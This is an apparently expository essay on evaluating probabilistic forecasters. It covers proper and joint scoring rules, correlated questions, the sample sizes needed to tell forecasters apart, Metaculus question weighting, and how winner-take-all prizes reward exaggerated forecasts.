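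Foster and Hart also give a simple way to improve a miscalibrated forecaster's forecasts as the answers come in. Their method replaces each forecast with the share of yeses on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error, for any sequence of answers. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that researchers have proved similar guarantees for the logarithmic score. If a forecaster in the fast world keeps reporting 0.48 while the answers arrive one by one, the replacement forecasts soon approach 0.9, and the Brier score falls from about 0.27 to about 0.09. That forecaster has made a real mistake, which anyone watching could have corrected. If the answers all arrive together, there are no earlier answers to average, so the method can't help.

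### Asking for all the answers at once

If a batch of questions will resolve on the same day, organisers can still ask in advance what the forecaster would predict after each possible sequence of answers. A joint forecast contains exactly this information.

Summing scores from separate questions elicits only marginal probabilities, so it does not reward forecasters for knowing how the questions are correlated. In the example of two benchmarks and one model release, a forecaster who knows about the shared release and one who thinks the benchmarks are independent both report 0.58 for each benchmark, so they receive the same score on every possible outcome.

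Organisers can instead treat the combination of answers as one outcome and take the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave it. By the chain rule of probability, this equals the sum of the scores of successive conditional forecasts:

ln P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the logarithmic score of a forecast made after seeing the earlier answers. The forecaster therefore gets the same total as they would by updating after each answer, even if the answers all arrive together, and the order of the questions doesn't matter.

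The forecaster who knows about the release gives yes on both benchmarks a probability of 0.49 (0.58 for the first times 0.845 for the second given the first) and scores −0.71 if that happens. The forecaster who assumes independence gives it 0.34 and scores −1.09. This forecaster does better if the answers differ, but that happens only 18% of the time. The expected scores are −1.15 for the forecaster who knows about the release and −1.36 for the one who assumes independence, so the joint score rewards knowing that the answers are linked.

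Other strictly proper rules can also elicit a joint forecast, but the logarithmic score is more practical because it uses only the probability given to the outcome that happened. For ten yes-or-no questions treated jointly, it needs the forecaster's probability for one combination of answers, while a Brier score would need the probabilities for all 1,024. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) cites a 1969 result by Robert Winkler that no other proper rule has this property when there are more than two possible outcomes.

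### How far behind can an honest forecaster fall?

Let F(x) be the probability of a set of answers x in the fast world and S(x) its probability in the slow world. The honest joint forecast is the mixture

P(x) = 0.4·F(x) + 0.6·S(x)

Since S(x) can't be negative, P(x) is at least 0.4·F(x). Taking logarithms gives

ln F(x) − ln P(x) ≤ ln(1/0.4) = 0.92

The left side is the lead of someone who was certain of the fast world and reported F. The same steps for the slow world give a maximum lead of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. In general, a forecaster who honestly reports the mixture scores at most ln(1/w) below someone who forecast as if certain of the right world, where w is the probability the honest forecaster gave that world in advance. This bound holds for every possible set of answers and any number of questions, even if the answers are not independent within each world.

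Separate scoring has no such limit, because each question adds the same expected amount to the lead. In the fast world, someone who reports 0.9 leads someone who reports 0.48 by an expected 0.9 ln(0.9/0.48) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.52) = 0.40 per question. In the slow world, someone who reports 0.2 leads someone who reports 0.48 by an expected 0.17 per question. The table gives the expected lead of someone who bet on the right world.

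| Questions | Fast world, separate scores | Fast world, joint score | Slow world, separate scores | Slow world, joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.92 | 17 | 0.51 |

A lead of 0.92 means the winner gave the actual answers 2.5 times the probability that the honest forecaster did. That is a fair reward for saying 100% instead of 40% about the one thing that turned out to matter. Scoring the questions separately in effect rewards that same guess once per question.

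Joint scoring still penalizes a wrong guess heavily. If the slow world occurs, a forecaster who bet on the fast one scores, in expectation, 13.1 less over ten questions than the honest forecaster.

Updating gives the same cap as joint scoring, because the scores of the updated forecasts add up to the joint score. If the first four answers are all yes, the honest forecaster falls behind the fast-world bettor by 0.63, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.01 on successive questions, and by hardly any more after that. Updating between batches also helps. If organisers ask ten questions each quarter and score them separately, and the pace of progress stays the same, the bettor's expected lead in the fast world is 4.0 in the first quarter but only about 0.04 in the second, because by then the honest forecaster is nearly sure of the pace too.

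The bound covers only worlds to which the honest forecaster gave some probability. Suppose AI progress turns out to be so rapid that each milestone had a 0.99 chance, and the forecaster had considered only the original two worlds. Anyone who reported 0.99 throughout would then gain on the forecaster with every question. If the forecaster had given this third world a 2% chance, they would trail by at most ln(50) ≈ 3.9. Even where the bound applies, it only limits the bettor's lead, so a prize for first place would still usually go to whoever bet on the right world.

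### What does a joint forecast cost?

The number of combinations doubles with every yes/no question, so ten questions have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Nobody can fill in a list that long by hand. Kadane made a similar complaint about Dawid's ideal forecaster, who must decide in advance how to respond to every piece of information that might arrive. He thought that even listing the possibilities was beyond human capability.

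Forecasters also contradict themselves more easily when the questions are linked. The probabilities of "A and B" and "A but not B" should add up to the probability of A, but they often don't when forecasters state each one separately. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which every set of questions contained four single events and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events included all the pieces of one single event, while in the other sets they were spread across different single events. Linking made the language models' forecasts less coherent, both for events about two assets and for events on two days. Part of this effect may arise simply because a linked set contains one more equality to violate.

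A less ambitious option is to ask only about selected combinations. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) pairs forecasting questions and asks a language model to rate from 0 to 10 whether combining them makes sense. A Trump victory in 2024 and US growth above 3.5% in 2025 would be a reasonable pair, since the first might affect the second. Ten questions have only 45 pairs, and the answers would show whether a forecaster understands which questions are correlated. But if organisers score each pair as a separate question and add up the results, the ln(1/w) bound no longer applies. Someone who bet on the fast world would, if it occurred, gain on the pairs as well as on the original questions.

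Conditional questions have a different drawback, because their incentive for honesty weakens as the condition becomes less likely. Organisers might ask, "If the laboratory releases its model by June, will any system score at least 90% on benchmark A by December?" and cancel the question if there is no release. The score remains proper as long as the forecaster can't influence the release, since their report affects the score only when the condition holds. A report that is 0.1 too high normally worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. If the forecaster thinks the condition has a 5% chance, it worsens the expected score by only 0.0005, which is hardly enough to justify an hour's thought. When the condition fails, the forecast is never tested, so after a fast year nobody can check forecasts that were conditional on a slow one.

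### Forecasting the driver first

A joint forecast needs far fewer numbers if the forecaster can name the shared driver. They give a probability for each of its possible values, then a probability for every question given each value. With two possible values and ten questions, that takes 21 numbers instead of the 1,023 needed to specify an arbitrary joint forecast. Good forecasters may already have estimated these numbers. Paleka and colleagues describe someone forecasting the politics of 2025 from September 2024, before the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate the probability of each answer under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then average the two. When questions are scored separately, the forecaster reports only the average, which doesn't show how the answers depend on the election.

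When the driver is an election, organisers can score forecasts of the official result and then score forecasts on each other question conditional on that result. If they did this in the two-world example, the honest forecaster and the fast-world bettor would give identical conditional forecasts, so the bettor's lead of 0.92 in the fast world would come entirely from the question about the driver.

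The pace of AI progress has no official result, so organisers could substitute something observable, such as whether a particular laboratory releases a model by June. But the answers may still be correlated after that is known. Alternatively, organisers can leave the driver unresolved and use the 21 numbers to calculate the mixture P(x) for the answers that occurred. The ln(1/w) bound still holds. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent within each world. If four of the milestones also depend on one company's plans, the forecaster should include those plans as a second driver.

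When forecasters can't name the driver, they can describe the dependence more loosely with a copula, a formula that combines marginal probabilities into a joint forecast. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) uses one for sports data. It simulates many games, counts how often three statistics all reach their thresholds, and compares that frequency with the product of the three separate frequencies. For ten AI questions, a forecaster could give ten marginal probabilities and one common correlation.

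Any counting method must avoid probabilities of 0, because a combination that never appears in the count would otherwise get a score of minus infinity if it happened. For a benchmark forecast based on as few as 20 past games, the sports paper adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives the same formula as in Dawid's example, (r + 1)/(n + 2), and it greatly improved the benchmark's logarithmic score.

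### One continuous question instead of a ladder

Some questions are linked by logic as well as by a shared driver. Suppose organisers ask whether the best score on a benchmark will reach 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% by December. All five questions are about the same number, and a score that reaches 80% has also reached 70%. Only six of the 32 combinations of answers are therefore possible, one for each interval in which the best score might fall.

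Organisers can ask for that number directly, with a probability for each interval. Consider a forecaster who gives the following probabilities:

| Best score | Below 50% | 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The probabilities of reaching the five thresholds are therefore 0.90, 0.75, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. If the best score is 84%, the first four answers are yes and the last is no. The logarithmic scores for the five separate forecasts add to −2.30, while the forecast on the single question scores ln 0.20 = −1.61. This is also the joint score of the ladder, because the conditional probabilities of passing the first four thresholds in turn and then missing the fifth multiply to 0.20.

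The difference matters most when organisers add more thresholds. Under separate scoring, asking about every percentage point instead of every tenth one would widen the gap between two forecasters roughly tenfold, although the benchmark would still produce only one result. With a single question, finer intervals barely change the gap between two smooth forecasts, and an honest mixture still trails by at most ln(1/w).

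The other common score for continuous questions is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(y) is the forecast probability that the result will be y or lower, and x is the result, the score is

∫ (F(y) − 1[x ≤ y])² dy

where 1[x ≤ y] is 1 if the result is y or lower and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for a yes/no question at threshold y, added up over every possible threshold. It amounts to an infinitely fine ladder whose total weight stays fixed, so organisers can't inflate it by adding thresholds. The CRPS gives credit for near misses, whereas the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to what happened. The VIEWS contest uses both. A forecaster who put most of their probability on 82% when the result was 84% would do well on the CRPS, but could do very badly on the logarithmic score if they had left almost nothing for 84%.

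## How many outcomes does it take to tell forecasters apart?

Most organisers don't collect joint forecasts. They score each question separately, add up the scores and treat the forecaster with the better total as the better forecaster. This works if there are enough independent questions. The number needed depends on how much the gap between two forecasters' totals varies by chance. We can work that out starting from a single question.

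### The score difference on one question

Suppose two forecasters report a and b on the same question, and the answer x is 1 or 0. The first forecaster's Brier score minus the second's is

(a − x)² − (b − x)² = a² − b² − 2x(a − b)

Lower scores are better, so a negative difference favours the first forecaster. If the first forecaster reports 0.9 and the second reports 0.2, the difference is −0.63 after a yes and +0.77 after a no.

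When the probability of a yes is p, the expected difference is (a − p)² − (b − p)². The uncertainty term p(1 − p) has dropped out because, as the statistician David Aldous notes in an article on how well tournaments identify the best forecasters, it is the same for every contestant. The only random part of the score difference is x, which is multiplied by 2(a − b), so the variance is

4(a − b)²p(1 − p)

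*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) derives the same formula to compare an AI system's forecasts with the prices on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A system that copies the market price has a score difference of zero on every question, so its record gives no evidence about its skill. Forecasts further from the market price give more evidence, but they also make the score difference noisier.

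### When all the disagreements point the same way

Over many questions, the variance of the total difference also includes the covariance of every pair. For questions i and j it is

4(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ) × Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The covariance between two forecasters' score differences on two questions depends on their forecasts as well as on how the answers are correlated. If the answers are positively correlated and one forecaster gives the higher probability on both questions, the covariance is positive and adds noise to the total score difference. If each forecaster gives the higher probability on one of the questions, the covariance is negative, which reduces the noise.

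If one forecaster reports 0.9 on all ten questions in the two-world example and another reports 0.2 on all of them, the standard deviation of the difference between their total scores is 5.1, compared with 2.2 if the questions were independent with the same marginal probabilities. If instead the first forecaster reports 0.9 on five questions and 0.2 on the other five, while the second does the reverse, the standard deviation falls to 1.6. This is lower than with independent questions because a fast year helps each forecaster on five questions and hurts them on the other five.

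People who disagree about AI timelines are usually in the first situation. On nearly every capability question, someone who expects fast progress will give a higher probability than someone who expects slow progress, so all the covariances are positive. Comparing their scores mostly shows which world occurred. In the fast world the forecaster at 0.9 leads by an expected 4.9 points over ten questions, and in the slow world the forecaster at 0.2 leads by the same amount. Two people who agree about the overall pace but disagree about which benchmarks will fall first are much easier to compare.

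The logarithmic score behaves the same way. On a yes/no question, the difference between two forecasters' scores can take only two values, one for each answer. The correlation between their score differences on two questions therefore equals the correlation between the two answers, with the sign reversed if the forecaster who gave the higher probability of "yes" on one question gave the lower probability on the other.

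### The effective number of outcomes

Suppose n score differences have the same variance v and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With m independent questions it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of outcomes, which is how many independent questions would carry as much information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent questions approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Fifty questions with an average correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3 independent ones, and five thousand would be worth only 3.3. In the two-world example, the correlation between answers is 0.47, so the ten questions are worth 1.9 independent ones. Adding more questions about the same year could not raise that above 2.1.

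An evaluator who ignores this will find differences in skill that don't exist. Suppose two forecasters report 0.38 and 0.58 on every question of a long two-world list. Both are 0.1 away from the correct marginal probability of 0.48, so they have the same expected Brier score. The standard comparison is a paired t-test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error, estimated from how much the differences vary from question to question. A ratio beyond about 2 counts as statistically significant. After 100 questions, the forecaster at 0.58 is typically ahead by 14 standard errors if the year was fast, and the forecaster at 0.38 is ahead by 7 if it was slow, so the test almost always finds a significant difference.

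The t-test fails because the variation within one batch doesn't reveal the shared driver's effect. The same fast year affected all the questions, and within that year the answers look independent. For the same reason, an evaluator can't estimate ρ from a single batch and has to either assume a value or collect several batches that had different drivers.

With several batches, the evaluator can average the score differences within each batch and treat each average as one observation. Suppose the pace of progress is drawn afresh for each batch of ten questions. Showing that an honest 0.48 is better than a constant 0.2 then takes about 52 batches by the usual standards explained below. With one question per batch it would take about 100, so asking ten questions only roughly halves the number of batches. At one batch a quarter, 52 batches take 13 years. The pace of AI progress probably persists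 from one quarter to the next, which would make the wait longer.

### How many questions does a test need?

Researchers usually ask for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The first means that the test wrongly finds a difference between equally good forecasters 5% of the time. The second means that it detects a real difference of the given size 80% of the time. To meet both standards, the expected score difference must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). With independent questions, that requires

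n ≈ 2.8² × variance / (expected difference)²

Suppose one forecaster reports the correct probability of 0.6 on every question, and another reports 0.5. The expected difference is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 4 × 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0096, so n is about 750. If the correct probability is 0.8 and the rival still reports 0.5, n is about 56. The table also shows how many questions are necessary when every pair of score differences has a small positive correlation. (The formulas assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is only a rough approximation in the last row.)

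| Correct report | Rival's report | Independent questions | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 750 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 165 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 56 | 125 | impossible |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 18 | 21 | 140 |

At a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of outcomes can't exceed 20, however long the list is. Distinguishing the 0.8 forecaster takes 56 effective outcomes, which would require an average correlation below 0.018, and distinguishing the 0.6 forecaster takes 750, which would require one below about 0.0013.

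The figure of 750 is high because the test has to distinguish a frequency of 0.60 from one of 0.55. The score difference equals 2(a − b) × ((a + b)/2 − x), so the forecaster at 0.6 leads whenever more than 55% of the questions resolve yes. An evaluator willing to assume that either 0.6 or 0.5 is exactly right could test the frequency against 0.5 instead, and would need only about 190 independent questions.

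Forecasters whose errors vary from question to question are also hard to separate. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates independent questions on which a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, competes against rivals who report that probability with random noise. With 100 questions, a t-test detects even a fairly large gap in skill less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the noisiest rival beats the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time, and a rival with half as much noise wins about 24% of the time.

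### Sample sizes in recent AI studies

Studies in 2025 and 2026 found the same limits for AI forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved predictions to show that a system's Brier score is better than the market's if its true edge is 0.02, and about 1,400 if its true edge is 0.01. These figures assume a one-sided test, independent questions, and a typical gap of 0.15 between the system's forecast and the market price. In their simulation, three artificial forecasters had measured edges of 0.003 to 0.005, which were still not statistically significant after 350 predictions.

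They consider it reasonable to assume independence for questions on varied topics. But they pick markets with high trading volume and trending activity, so several questions in a round could easily be about the same big news story. If the score differences had an average correlation of 0.05, the 350 predictions would be equivalent to 19 independent ones, and the smallest detectable edge would be about 0.09.

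Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether groups of three language models forecast better after reading one another's reasoning. The smallest improvement they could detect with 80% power was between 0.023 and 0.061 on the logarithmic score, depending on the condition. When three different models had the same background information, discussion improved the score by 0.020, which was statistically significant. When each model had different information, the improvement was 0.022 but not statistically significant. The forecasts changed more erratically in this second condition, so the score differences had twice the standard deviation.

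A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, makes this point about studies in which people choose between the answers of two AI models. If people truly prefer one model 56% of the time, a study needs about 731 independent judgments to detect the preference with 90% power, so a study with 500 may well miss it.

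One remedy is to ask many more questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to write and resolve 1,499 questions, most of them based on news articles. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on them, against 0.149 for GPT-5. Under the assumptions in *Foresight Arena*, detecting a gap of 0.015 takes about 620 independent questions, so 1,499 would be more than enough if they were independent. But an average correlation of only 0.001 between the score differences on different questions would make the 1,499 about as informative as 600 independent ones.

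To check that the questions were diverse, Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of questions on the same topic, and it rated only 2% of the pairs as quite similar. But a single development can still affect questions about different events. For example, the set included 121 questions on Gaza war diplomacy, and one ceasefire agreement could affect many of them. How much this matters depends on how the models disagree. If one model were consistently more optimistic about a ceasefire, the correlations would add up, but if each model gave the higher probability on about half the questions, the correlations would largely cancel.

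### Metaculus' question weights

Metaculus tried to allow for correlation in the tournament for AI forecasting bots that it launched in July 2024, with more than 300 yes/no questions and $30,000 in prizes. It also paid ten experienced forecasters to answer 100 of the questions, so that it could compare the bots with the median human forecast. Many of the questions were variations on one another, such as whether a quantity would exceed 0, 1 or 2. In an analysis published before the tournament ended, Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of

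log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1)

A question on its own gets a weight of 1. In a group of three, each question gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The largest group in the tournament had six questions and a total weight of 2.4. When a question is repeated, the first repeat gets a weight of 1/2, the second gets 1/3, and so on.

The weights changed the rankings considerably. One of Metaculus' own bots rose from 13th to 6th because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as 1.5 questions. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. These changes show that the original ranking was sensitive to how the questions were weighted, but not that the new ranking is closer to the bots' true skill.

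Metaculus compared the bots with the humans using a weighted t-test, which replaces the number of questions with the sum of their weights. The most active bots had a total weight of 47. The bot with the best average score against the humans had a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 28 points, where 0 means equal performance. A bot with a total weight of 5 had an interval from −115 to 130. No bot was significantly better than the humans, and eight were significantly worse.

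Weighting doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest if organisers fix the weights before anyone forecasts, because a weighted sum of proper scores is still proper. Metaculus planned to assign weights at launch starting with the following tournament, when they would also affect prizes. Weights chosen after the answers are known could depend on those answers, which would distort the incentive and let an organiser favour a particular result.

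It is less clear whether the weights measure information correctly. If we treat a group's total weight as its effective number of outcomes, we can solve for the correlation the formula implies. It is 0.89 for a group of two, 0.50 for three, 0.30 for six and 0.16 for 64. Questions in larger groups are not inherently less correlated, so this decline is a by-product of the formula. The total weight also keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the group's size, whereas the effective number at a fixed correlation ρ levels off at 1/ρ. For 64 questions with a correlation of 0.3, the total weight is 5.9 and the effective number is 3.2.

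Drivers that connect different groups cause a bigger error. Suppose a tournament asks three questions about each of ten AI benchmarks. The score differences have a correlation of 0.5 within a benchmark and, because of the shared pace of progress, 0.3 between benchmarks. Under the weights, these 30 questions count as 15 independent ones. But the average correlation is 0.31, so the formula for the effective number gives 3. The confidence interval should therefore be more than twice as wide as the one from the weighted test.

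Metaculus acknowledges that its method doesn't capture the full covariance between questions. It checked the t-test by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples of the questions and recalculates the average score, and got similar results. But bootstrapping individual questions also treats them as independent, so it can't reveal a driver they all share. An evaluator could instead resample whole groups of related questions or, if one driver affects the entire tournament, whole tournaments.

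### How long would it take to assess election forecasts?

US presidential elections produce about one independent national outcome every four years. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how many elections are needed for a better forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a worse one. This standard is looser than 80% power in a significance test and takes about a third as many outcomes. The paper also assumes that elections are independent and that a forecaster's skill never changes, and both assumptions lower the number of elections needed.

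A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to be reliably ahead of someone who tosses a coin. If the favourite truly has an 89% chance in every election, a forecaster who says 89% needs 28 years to be reliably ahead of one who says 50%, but 2,588 years to be ahead of one who says 85%. The second figure is so large because the better forecaster leads only if the favourite wins more than 87% of the elections, the midpoint between 85% and 89%, and it takes several hundred elections for a favourite with an 89% chance to reliably do so.

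State results help less than their number suggests. For N states in each of T elections, Grimmer and colleagues derive a variance for a forecaster's measured accuracy of

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance for a single state and ρ is the correlation between states in the same election. This is the effective-number formula with T separate batches. Adding states shrinks only the first term, while adding elections shrinks both. In a simulation that treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, it took 14 to 22 elections to distinguish that model from four rival forecasts by their Brier scores on the states. When they compared errors in the predicted electoral votes, it took between 39 and more than 1,000.

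The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on *The Economist*'s election model, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agreed that nobody could rank the reasonable forecasts by their accuracy, but thought "decades to millennia" was an overstatement for telling a forecaster from a coin toss, because the estimate uses only who won each election and forecasters also predict the margin. In 1984 and 1996, for instance, forecasters could see well in advance that one candidate was strongly favoured. Grimmer and colleagues answered that it would still take 48 years to distinguish a forecaster who picks the winner 85% of the time from a coin toss. Gelman responded that this calculation also ignores the margins.

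Margins can carry much more information than knowing only who won. Suppose one forecaster expects a candidate to win by 18 points and another expects a 6-point win, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. The first gives the candidate a nearly 100% chance of winning and the second gives 93%, so a win barely separates them. If the actual margin is 17 points, that result was about 42 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Similarly, the best score on an AI benchmark distinguishes two forecasters better than whether that score passed 90%.

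An election's margin is still a single number that depends on that year's circumstances. It can show that a forecast was far off, but it would take hundreds of elections to distinguish two forecasters who expected margins of 17 and 18 points, even if every margin were recorded exactly.

### Rare events

A forecaster can be right and still trail for decades if the event is rare. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a worldwide pandemic, or another large catastrophe, with a 2% chance of happening. Treat this as the chance in each year, and suppose one forecaster correctly reports 2% every year while another reports 0. In a year without a catastrophe, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0. The forecaster who says 2% therefore falls slightly further behind every year until a catastrophe happens. The probability that none has happened after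 ten years is

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

so the correct forecaster is behind with probability 0.82. They are still more likely than not to be behind after 34 years.

The first catastrophe reverses the ranking under the Brier score. The forecaster at 2% receives a penalty of 0.9604 and the forecaster at 0 a penalty of 1. The difference of 0.0396 outweighs the penalties the 2% forecaster accumulated over up to 98 years without a catastrophe. (The essay says that the 2% forecaster will have the poorer record once the catastrophe occurs, but under the Brier score that forecaster's record is normally poorer only until then.) Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who reported 0 scores minus infinity.

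Distinguishing two forecasters who both take the risk seriously is far harder. If the true probability is 2% a year, the formula for independent questions implies that it would take about 6,000 yearly forecasts to show that a forecast of 2% is better than one of 1%. Evaluators can reach that number sooner by asking about several kinds of catastrophe, but this helps only if the catastrophes have separate causes. With ten independent risks of 2% a year each, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is 87%. If a single cause would trigger all ten, the chance is 18%.

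## What happens when only the best forecaster wins?

A short or correlated record can't show who the better forecaster is, but organisers usually give the prize to whoever has the best total. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that hardly anyone outside experimental laboratories pays forecasters their scores. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer. The prize can also be a title, such as "superforecaster", which the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, gave to its top 2%.

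The guarantee of a proper scoring rule doesn't extend to such prizes, because it concerns the expected score and a prize depends on rank.

### One question and two rivals

Suppose a contest has one question, and two rivals have reported 0.1 and 0.9. A third forecaster believes 0.5 and reports it. If the answer is yes, the Brier scores are 0.81, 0.01 and 0.25, so the rival at 0.9 wins with the lowest score. If the answer is no, the rival at 0.1 wins. The third forecaster has the best expected score of the three by their own estimate, but cannot win. If they reported 0.95 instead, they would win whenever the answer is yes, which they consider 50% likely, but their expected score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.45.

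Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, who put the probability of a yes at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the answer is no, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 0.9 while the second stays honest, the first wins if the answer is yes, which that forecaster considers 80% likely.

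Both examples assume that the forecaster knows what the others will report. Suppose instead that there is one rival, whose report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the answer turns out to be. A report of r then beats the rival with probability r after a yes and 1 − r after a no. Someone who believes q expects to win with probability

q·r + (1 − q)(1 − r)

This is the expected payment under the naive rule that rewards exaggeration, so the best report is again 0 or 1. A proper score combined with a prize for the better forecaster can therefore give the same incentive as an improper one.

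Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied the intermediate case, in which two forecasters answer one question and each cares both about their proper score and about beating the other. They found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. In the simplified contest above, if winning is worth a bonus B and the forecaster also pays their Brier score as a penalty, the best report is

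q + B(2q − 1)/2

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. With a bonus of 0.5, a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.8. With a bonus of 1.5 or more, they report 1. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that forecasters who are well calibrated in private will therefore look overconfident in public. A reader who knows how much the forecasters care about winning can correct for it, but a reader who takes the reports at face value will be misled.

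Exaggeration helps because it makes the score more variable. To win, a forecaster must beat the best of the other scores. If their own expected score is not good enough to do that, they need an unusually good result, and a riskier set of forecasts makes one more likely. It also makes unusually bad results more likely, but these cost nothing when second place and last place both pay zero. (Risk-averse forecasters who are paid by score err the other way, towards the middle.)

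### Ten questions, three entrants

Suppose the honest forecaster in the two-world example, who reports 0.48 on all ten questions, enters a contest against two rivals. One bets on the slow world and reports 0.2 on every question, and the other bets on the fast world and reports 0.9. When every entrant gives a constant report, the one closest to the share of questions that resolve yes wins. The honest forecaster therefore wins only if that share is between 0.34 and 0.69, the midpoints between 0.48 and the rivals' reports.

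| Report on every question | Expected total Brier score | Wins if the number of yeses is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 2.5 | 4 to 6 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 3 or fewer | 53% |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 7 or more | 40% |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but by far the worst chance of winning. Their total will be between 2.3 and 2.7 however the questions resolve. The entrant who forecasts 0.9 can score anything from 0.1 to 8.1, and will probably score close to 1 in a fast year.

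The honest forecaster does much better against either rival alone, beating the one who forecasts 0.2 about 47% of the time and the one who forecasts 0.9 about 60% of the time. The honest forecaster rarely wins against both because, whichever world occurs, one of the rivals has bet on it.

If the honest forecaster wanted the prize and could guess the other entries, they could report 0.2 on nine questions and 0.19 on the tenth. They would then beat the entrant at 0.2 whenever the tenth question resolved no, and their chance of winning would rise from 8% to 48%. Their expected total score would worsen from 2.5 to 3.3, and the organisers would learn almost nothing about what the forecaster believed.

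Asking more questions solves the problem if the questions are independent, but makes it worse if they share a driver. The table shows the honest forecaster's chance of beating the same two rivals, with ties split evenly.

| Questions | Two-world example | Independent questions with probability 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 65% |
| 20 | 5% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.03% | over 99% |

When the same factor affects every question on a long list, the share that resolve yes will be close to 0.2 or 0.9 rather than 0.48. The honest forecaster, who reports 0.48 on each question, could therefore win only through a very unlikely result.

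The logarithmic score gives the same result. Suppose three forecasters, who always report 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3, compete on Paleka and colleagues' example of coins with a shared bias. The one who reports 1/2 wins only if the share of heads falls between about 41.5% and 58.5%. The chance of that is 14% with ten flips and about 4% with a hundred.

Under joint scoring, the honest forecaster can never beat both gamblers outright. The honest joint forecast is a weighted average of the gamblers' forecasts, so whatever the answers are, at least one gambler gave them a probability at least as high as the honest forecaster did.

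### Do contestants really play to win?

Some forecasters openly say that they adjust their probabilities to improve their chance of winning. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games, run by the data-science website Kaggle. As Witkowski and colleagues recount, he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. He beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by his employer, Battelle. In an interview quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that his honest probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five finish and that the optimised submission raised it to 25%. Part of that gain may have come from entering twice, which the rules allowed.

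A cruder change to an entry can also raise its chance of winning. *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* estimates that, in the 2014 edition of the same contest, calling a single first-round upset with certainty would have raised the writer's chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. The contest used the logarithmic score, under which being certain and wrong is disastrous, but a contestant who was going to lose anyway had little reason to avoid that risk.

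Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who wrote, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". He estimated his chance of winning as the probability that his predictions were right, divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. By this estimate, a likely scenario that everyone else has also forecast gives him a smaller chance of winning than a less likely one that only he has forecast.

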